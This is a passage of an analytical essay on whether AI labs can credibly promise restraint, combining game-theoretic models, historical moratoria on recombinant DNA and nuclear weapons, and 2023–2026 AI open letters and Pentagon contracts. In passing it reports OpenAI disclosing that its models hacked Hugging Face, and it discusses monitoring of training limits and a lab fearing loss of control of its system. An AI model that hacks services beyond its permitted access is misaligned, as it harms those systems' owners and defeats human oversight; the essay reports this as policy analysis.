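Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are much more pessimistic. They model two states that are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker so strongly that a state does better by striking a peaceful neighbour than by leaving it alone. If it does, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise in a stag hunt. Neither state has secret preferences, but each has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the attacker's advantage. The corresponding question for labs would be whether a few months' lead in AI is decisive.

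Suppose two labs have the payoffs of the two-lab game if the true reading is above 0 and are in a prisoner's dilemma otherwise. Each lab knows that its rival's reading is equally likely to be anywhere within 3 points of its own. A lab that reads below −3 is sure it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A lab restrains only if it is at least 2/3 sure that its rival will, so it must be at least 2/3 sure that the rival reads above −3, which requires a reading of at least −2. But if every lab below −2 races, restraint requires a reading of at least −1, then 0, then 1, and so on without end. Even a lab that reads 100 therefore races, although it is certain that joint restraint is best for both labs and that its rival is certain of this too.

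In the earlier example with readings of a danger, restraint was best for some labs even against a racing rival, so confidence could spread from them too. Acharya and Ramsay's model has no such labs, so only fear can spread. Whether their result applies to AI therefore depends partly on whether any lab could see a danger so great that it would stop alone.

In this model, if only one state can speak and it has a finite number of messages to choose from, its messages do not change the outcome. If each state can send one of two messages, Acharya and Ramsay find conditions under which neither ever cooperates. They don't prove this for every game of the kind they study, and they note that their findings do not directly contradict Baliga and Sjöström's.

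The models differ in two assumptions. Baliga and Sjöström's players are unsure of each other's private costs, which are unrelated, whereas Acharya and Ramsay's are unsure of a common fact, so their readings of it are closely related. This close relation can't fully explain the models' different results, because Baliga and Morris, in a paper that Acharya and Ramsay discuss, built an example with related information in which even one-sided talk helps. Acharya and Ramsay emphasize the common fact. When a lab's reluctance is in doubt, a promise can reveal something that only the speaker knows. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two states can each be certain that both would return cooperation and still fail to cooperate, because of doubts several levels up about what the other thinks they think.

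Real labs probably have both kinds of doubt. When Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would like more time, they were describing their own preferences, and talk might resolve doubts about those. Bessent's fear that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is a claim about the world. Lab heads can't settle it by assuring one another of their good intentions, though evidence they could all see together might help.

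### Two promises from AI labs

Actual promises are also harder to read than messages in a game, because a company's other actions affect what its words mean. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the term "beneficence signalling" for the ways AI developers tell one another, regulators and the public that their work is good for society. Rosenstock argues that a statement of commitment signals good intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably act on them. Two useful questions are how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it implies, and how much the company gives up by sending it. Some signals require no change in behaviour, while others may require so much that a company can't send them and stay competitive.

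In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually strong promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. If the leading lab believed this promise, it would have less reason to fear that OpenAI would overtake it while it spent time on safety.

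OpenAI's promise to stand aside was easy to make in 2018, when it was a non-profit without a large commercial business to lose. It is now seeking investment at a valuation above a trillion dollars, and keeping the promise could mean giving its market to a competitor. The promise also fails the self-signalling test, because an OpenAI that never meant to stand aside would still have wanted the leader to slow down. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. It has not announced that any rival meets these conditions, so the promise is untested. Given the distrust between Altman and Amodei, Anthropic would be unwise to rely on it.

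Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

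Critics thought that Anthropic had abandoned the pledge just as keeping it might have started to require sacrifices. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. On this reading, rivals should have discounted the pledge from the start, since Anthropic could rewrite it whenever it liked.

The two-lab table shows why it is hard to choose between these accounts. The old pledge applied whatever rivals did, so it committed Anthropic to accept 0 rather than 2 if they raced. A company that preferred joint restraint but had come to expect its rivals to race would withdraw such a pledge, and so would a company that would race even if all its rivals stopped. Rivals could learn more from what Anthropic does when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic later delayed a model's early training, which is some evidence of that kind, though the company itself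 reported the delay and the reasons for it.

The new policy is in one respect easier to believe, because it requires Anthropic to hold back only when doing so would harm it relatively little. It is also less useful to a rival. Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant, and in a close race it may nearly always decide that it isn't. If two labs adopted this policy, the leader would slow down only until the other caught up, and then both would race.

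## Have public declarations of restraint held in earlier contests?

OpenAI's promise to stand aside is untested and Anthropic has rewritten its pledge, so neither is much evidence of how rivals behave once someone has promised restraint. Older contests offer more evidence, because scientists and governments have several times promised restraint in public, with no body to enforce it, and then faced the consequences for months or years.

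### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 to discuss the request.

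The result was a letter with eleven signatures, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which the journal *Science* published on 26 July. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment:

- Building plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins.
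- Linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

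Several of the scientists who asked others to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were leading that work themselves. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had already built plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance, and Paul Berg's laboratory had joined the DNA of a monkey virus to bacterial genes. Other researchers had some reason to believe them, because few people had more to lose from a halt.

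Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone observed the moratorium, though many scientists were dismayed by its terms and the way the group had announced it. The National Library of Medicine agrees. Neither account describes any check on laboratories, and Berg is not a neutral witness, so "everyone" may mean only that nobody was caught. But the claim is plausible, because the letter calling for the moratorium mentions only "several groups" planning such experiments, and biologists get credit for results by publishing them, which would have exposed a breach.

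The halt ended on schedule. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, who made up more than a tenth of the participants. Over the objections of some prominent members, they concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health and its counterparts abroad later issued. By Berg's account, they had little data. They had not shown that the experiments were safe, but they had agreed on how to contain them, and the letter had named containment as one of two conditions for ending the halt. By 2004, the overwhelming view was that the experiments had never posed a danger.

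Berg attributes the success to the scientists doing the work, who raised the alarm themselves, acted before an entrenched opposition could form, and wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. He doubted that the same method would work on later disputes, which were often "beset with economic self-interest". There was little economic self-interest in 1975. The conference's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), observed that the new techniques had not yet had any practical application.

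### The nuclear test halt, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, Soviet and Western experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a system for monitoring nuclear tests. On 22 August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". This was a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that takes effect only if named others do the same. Britain, the only other nuclear power at the time, joined the halt. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that stopping tests was not disarmament and would matter if it led to more substantial agreements.

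The Soviet Union broke Eisenhower's condition almost at once. Negotiations opened on 31 October, and on 7 November Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet tests were continuing. Under that condition, the United States could have resumed its own tests, ending the halt after about a week. It did not, and the Soviet tests stopped that month.

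Compliance was easier to check for tests in the air than for those underground, because explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris around the world, while an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that the experts had based their assessment of the system for detecting underground tests largely on a single explosion. New data from American tests in October 1958 then suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and the two sides argued about this for the rest of the talks.

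The deadline and the fear of falling behind encouraged preparations for the next round of tests. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* shows that the US defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had ordered preparations for a limited series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. In the autumn of 1959, Time reported that Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York wanted to resume testing because "we cannot afford to fall behind". Bessent made much the same argument about China in 2026.

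The United States and Britain extended their halt in nuclear testing to 31 December 1959, and the Soviet Union said it would not test again until another country did. Time wrote that Washington had to either risk the propaganda loss of going first or let the suspension stand. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American promise would lapse in two days. He considered the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption beforehand.

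The United States and Britain did not test for another twenty months. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing Western threats and the French tests. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than 50 by the end of the year, including the largest in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while the promise still stood. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

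The halt had lasted nearly three years, more than half of them after the American promise expired. It probably lasted because whoever tested first would take the blame, which gave each side a reason to wait. The blame works like the 1.5-point penalty in the two-lab game, and it fails as a deterrent once the gain from breaking the promise outweighs the embarrassment. For the Soviet Union in 1961, new weapons and a show of strength over Berlin evidently did outweigh it. The Soviet Union also gained a head start, because it knew when the halt would end and the United States did not.

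In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which they could not reliably tell from earthquakes.

### A later halt and the tests nobody can see

The largest nuclear powers have kept a second voluntary halt to nuclear testing since the 1990s. It has lasted about ten times as long as the first, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was meant to make it permanent, has never come into force. By September 2026, the halt itself was in question, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

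The dispute is about alleged nuclear tests too small for the treaty's monitoring stations to detect. In February 2026, Tandon reported in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, had said the United States was ready to carry out small tests to match those it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret. His main evidence was a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 near China's old test site on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and the organisation that runs the monitoring stations detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. But the stations detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the United States put the 2020 event at ten tonnes, according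 to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”* (2026). The article also quotes a Russian ambassador's warning that an American return to testing would set off a "domino effect".

A rival may be testing in secret even if monitors detect nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival tests in secret, and that half of all secret testers would eventually set off an explosion large enough to detect. After years without a detection, the chance that the rival is cheating is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percent. But if the rival knows the detection limit and stays below it, the lack of detections is not evidence either way, and the chance remains 30 percent. That leaves 70 percent confidence in the rival, and restraint in the two-lab game requires more than 2/3, so a little extra suspicion would end the halt whether or not anybody had cheated.

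### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 to 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and depth charges. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ballistic missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He said it would do this however the Soviets responded, and he invited President Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same.

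Gorbachev answered eight days later, also on television. He promised to eliminate nuclear mines, artillery shells and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin took on these promises for Russia and added specific targets, including eliminating a third of the sea-based tactical weapons and half of the air-launched ones.

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls these promises "reciprocal unilateral commitments". They were politically but not legally binding, and each side could verify the other's only through its own intelligence. They were made in speeches, so nobody had defined what counted as eliminating a warhead, and they had no deadline.

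Even so, both sides carried out much of what they had promised. The Soviet weapons in the other republics reportedly all reached Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that the country had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters and moved the rest into central storage.

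The exception is Russia's promise to eliminate warheads for its ground forces. In 2005, a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether his country would carry out every pledge. In 2020, the US government concluded that Russia had not kept this one, since it still had nuclear warheads for its Iskander short-range missiles. In 2022, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that Washington had found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the 2020 finding has more specific evidence behind it.

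The United States has since made less of its judgement public. The U.S. State Department's *Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments* (2023) still had a chapter on the initiatives, but the department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) does not. The omission does not show whether Russia has kept its promises.

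The two governments' motives explain the pattern better than the publicity does. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that Moscow's main concern was control of its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and that Washington had much the same reasons. Both governments wanted most of these weapons out of the field anyway. In the two-lab table, this is as if each lab preferred restraining alone to racing against a rival that also races. Bush could promise to act regardless because he did not need to be confident about what Gorbachev would do. His speech may still have made it easier for Gorbachev to go as far as he did. Each side kept weapons it still valued. American officials insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, which the United States retired only after a 2010 review, and Russia kept warheads for its ground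 forces.

### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly repeated the statement.

Both statements were declarations of belief that required no action, so there was nothing to inspect and hardly anything to break. They could still be useful, because a government that fears a surprise attack may be tempted to strike first, and learning that its rival sees no prospect of victory weakens that fear. But a government that thought it could win would also have every reason to sign, so the statements fail Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test.

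Very different events followed the 1985 and 2022 statements. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. In February 2022, seven weeks after the five powers' statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and it has since made veiled threats to use nuclear weapons. Both statements used the same wording, so the wording probably explains little of the difference. In 1985, both leaders wanted an agreement and went on to negotiate one.

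### How the cases compare

| | Parties | Could rivals see cheating? | Gain from cheating | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Several groups of scientists | Yes, if the results were published | Scientific credit | A meeting in early 1975 | Held about seven months, ended as planned |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | Yes in the air, often not underground | Better weapons, a show of strength | One year, extended, then lapsed | Held nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed |
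| Tactical weapons, from 1991 | Two governments | Only through their own intelligence | Small for most weapons | None | Largely kept, apart from Russia's ground forces |
| "Cannot be won", 1985 and 2022 | Two, then five governments | Nothing to see | None | None | No act to keep or break |

Four cases are too few to separate the causes, and people may remember these because they were unusual. Still, the gain from cheating seems to matter most. The promises on tactical nuclear weapons were harder to verify than the moratorium on nuclear tests, yet they lasted longer because neither side much wanted the weapons it had given up. Being able to detect a breach did not prevent one in 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

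Deadlines had opposite effects. The biologists agreed to wait until a meeting that would decide what came next, so a laboratory that waited knew it would lose months at most. Eisenhower's promise expired on a set date, and his defence secretary planned for the day after. The number of parties mattered less than the theory would suggest, though all these groups were small. The second test halt, for example, has involved more governments than the first and has lasted far longer.

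### Where AI fits

The letter on recombinant DNA looks most like the warnings from AI researchers. Its signatories were also experts worried about their own work, and only a few groups could do the experiments. But they named two types of experiment, so every biologist could tell what the halt covered, which is much harder with a promise to "pace" development. They also ran their own laboratories, whereas the researchers who doubt the AI race mostly don't decide what their companies train. A biologist who kept a result secret lost the credit for it, but an AI lab can still benefit from a secret model by using it for research. Berg's warning about economic self-interest applies to companies seeking valuations in the trillions. The scientists at Asilomar could also fall back on containment, and AI labs have no agreed equivalent.

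The nuclear test halt is closer to the race between the United States and China. It involved a few mistrustful governments, each afraid of falling behind, and cheating that others could only partly detect. Eisenhower continued weapons research throughout, and labs that paused large training runs could likewise keep improving their methods and be ready to restart. A restart after a long pause might then be sudden, as it was in 1961. Cheating on a training limit may be harder to detect than a nuclear test, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what it computes. Governments also have less control over who takes part in the AI race, since companies do most of the work and it would take a law or an order to stop them.

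The closest AI equivalent to the tactical weapons would be systems that a lab has its own reasons to hold back. The training delay that Anthropic reported may be one example, since a company that fears losing control of its system does not need a rival's promise before it waits. Such announcements could spread as Bush's did, with each lab giving up what it had begun to see as a liability. They would be less likely to cover the most capable models, which bring in customers and investment. Declarations at AI summits have often been joint statements that AI could be catastrophic. These are closer to the 1985 statement, and their value would depend on whether the signatories were already willing to negotiate limits.

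## What have open letters about AI made known, and to whom?

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA could carry out its request themselves by not running the experiments. Most people who sign open letters about AI are professors, public figures or employees who have no training run to stop, so they ask others to act. Their letters can instead change what people believe about one another. Five letters from 2023 to 2026 differ considerably in whose beliefs they could change, and about what.

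### A pause, a sentence and a ban

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

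Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online overview, reports that Elon Musk was the only leader of a major AI company to do so. Each lab head could therefore see that many respected researchers wanted a pause and that no rival at the front of the race had publicly supported one. An open letter also shows who has not signed, so a lab head who had hoped the others might join could reasonably have lowered p after reading the list.

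No pause followed. Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* (2024) reported fifteen months later that the race had sped up, first between OpenAI and Google and then among all the big technology companies. Musk incorporated his own AI company in the same month as the letter, and cynics suggested that he wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up. He would have gained from a pause at OpenAI whether or not he meant to hold back himself, so his support fails Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test. The terms also suited a latecomer, because a limit set at GPT-4 left a company without such a model free to spend the six months building one. Musk had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere, but rivals couldn't tell from his signature.

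Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The overview says that every major AI company leader supported it, but TIME noted that nobody from Meta was on the list of signatories. Unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no restrictions.

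The heads of three rival labs had now signed the same warning and could see one another's names on it. Each knew that the others were publicly worried, and knew that the others knew, which is close to what the five imagined lab heads lacked. They kept racing, as the two-lab game predicts, since the warning, like Reagan and Gorbachev's statement, declared a belief and didn't commit anyone to act. One case can't show whether the race would have been faster without the warning.

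The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

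The heads of the leading labs did not sign the statement and learned little about one another from it. Politicians may have learned more. A member of Congress who privately favours a ban may keep quiet for fear that voters or party colleagues would think the idea eccentric, and a list of signatories from both parties reduces that fear. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work and that enforcing one would be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. No government has adopted the ban.

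### Showing rivals where the others stand

In February 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time.

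Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter called We Will Not Be Divided. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and continue to refuse permission for those two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their argument that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and their reply that "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Reece (2026) quotes the letter's stated purpose, "to create shared understanding and solidarity in the face of this pressure". Of the five letters, this one relies most openly on what rivals know about each other.

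The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, party or advocacy group. They verified that each signatory worked at one of the two companies, and let signatories withhold their names. By the afternoon of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. Soon afterwards, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of all signatories had given their names. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

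Verified anonymity is a sensible remedy for preference falsification. An employee can report an unpopular view without her manager finding out, and readers can trust the count as far as they trust the organisers. But an executive can't tell from an anonymous signature whether the signatory would be hard to replace, and signing doesn't commit the signatory to anything. The signatories were also few compared with the companies' workforces. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI somewhat under 10,000, so the first 40 or 50 signatories from OpenAI were about one in 200 of its staff.

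In a second letter, sent only to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, more than 100 of the company's AI employees asked for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. The letter could strengthen his influence inside Google, but it could not show OpenAI's staff what Google's staff wanted.

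For a day, the public letter seemed to work. On 27 February, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. According to The Decoder, he also told them that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract.

### What the companies then signed

OpenAI signed that contract the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes". It rules out using the system to direct weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the government's own rules set that limit.

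OpenAI gives several reasons why its red lines would hold anyway. The contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen it. The models run only in the cloud, which OpenAI says rules out using them to power fully autonomous weapons. The company keeps control of its safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers stay involved. These are constraints if they work as described, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

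On 2 March, the company announced additional wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a widespread backlash.

Later disclosures made the situation less clear. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this means little, because the government had not yet released the contracts for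 their work on classified networks.

A companion article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), reports a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft that OpenAI rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the expanded contract three weeks before its employees wrote their letter. It is not publicly known which version OpenAI accepted, or whether it covered surveillance or weapons.

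On 27 April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Within hours, news broke of a classified AI deal between Google and the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees had signed the request and that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose".

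Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no veto over how the military uses them, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls the deal more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The contract is classified, so the reported terms come from anonymous sources. Google had shown some restraint in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

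Both companies say they hold the red lines their employees asked for, and both signed contracts that critics say don't secure them. The letter's reasoning was mistaken, which helps explain this outcome. According to the letter, the companies might give in because neither knew where the other stood. But OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood, since Anthropic had refused publicly, and that refusal made OpenAI's signature more valuable to the Pentagon. A company that signed got the work, while one that held out risked Anthropic's fate. Hegseth carried out his threat against Anthropic, and a federal judge did not overturn the label until August. xAI had also agreed to terms earlier that week, so a joint refusal by the other three would not have left the military without a model.

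OpenAI says instead that it wanted to calm the dispute, that it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and that it told the government Anthropic should not be labelled a risk. The employees probably did achieve something. They and Anthropic had stated the red lines in public before the contract appeared, which gave critics a standard to judge it by, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance wording within three days. It is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed to that backlash.

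### A request for tools

In Pacing the Frontier, published on 28 July 2026, employees of rival labs asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work of designing their successors, and that progress would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

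The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the Pacing the Frontier list made that day. The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison reports 1,324 by early August. Thezvi also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

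| Employer | Signatories at launch | That evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

The shares of staff who signed are rough. Google's staff figure seems to cover only its AI division, although people from other parts of the company also signed, and all the totals include recruiters and salespeople. A low share is also hard to interpret, since people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not heard of the statement in time.

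The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta's AI division (Shengjia Zhao) and the start-up Thinking Machines (John Schulman), along with Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Amodei was the only chief executive of a large lab among the prominent signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman did not sign, but Axios reported that he spoke the next day of having discussed the "need" to slow down.

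The list also had visible gaps. Thezvi noticed the absence of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The four companies in the table account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures at launch, so the list disclosed almost nothing about labs in China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". For a rival trying to predict Meta, Zuckerberg's complaint is a better guide than the chief scientist's signature.

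Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many of them don't want a pause but do want the option to slow down later. This is partly why they asked for tools instead of a pause. The tools also address a problem that no lab can solve by announcing good intentions. Experts told Nolan that a company can't credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI proposed starting with more openness at home about training runs and the models that labs use internally, and then building ways for rival countries to check on each other. His colleague Geoff Penington said antitrust law was another obstacle.

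The mild request also drew signatures from people who agree on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. An OpenAI colleague who goes by viemccoy signed while opposing any halt. Dean Ball, the critic of the Superintelligence Statement, had since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger signed as well. Nobody could have inferred from Coxon's July signature that he would resign in protest some six weeks later.

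This breadth reduces what a reader can learn from any one signature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival thinks half of a lab's senior staff would back a joint slowdown. If 90 percent of those supporters and 60 percent of the others would sign a mild statement, a signature raises the rival's estimate that the signer backs a slowdown from 50 to only 60 percent. A demand for a slowdown now might attract 30 percent of the supporters and 2 percent of the others. Signing that would raise the estimate to about 94 percent, but only 16 people in 100 would sign, compared with 75 for the mild version. Any organiser who wants a list that is both long and informative faces this trade-off.

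Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the organisers had given up too much and accused them of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objected that "address emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents to one reader and human extinction to another. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. But the ambiguity does weaken common knowledge, which Lewis held to require that people share the standards by which they interpret an event. Here everyone could see the same list of signatories and still disagree about what they had meant.

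Even so, the list changed some informed people's minds. Thezvi took it as strong evidence that support was wider than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publishes AI forecasts, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI sensibly, though partly because of other events in the previous two months. Both men follow the labs closely, so if the list surprised them, it probably surprised many officials too.

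Washington's response is harder to attribute to the statement. Congressman Ted Lieu linked the statement to a bill for an AI kill switch. In September, Bessent ruled out a pause, which the signatories hadn't asked for. The labs' employees had asked a government to help them coordinate. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the labs themselves to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

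### Should researchers say more than they do?

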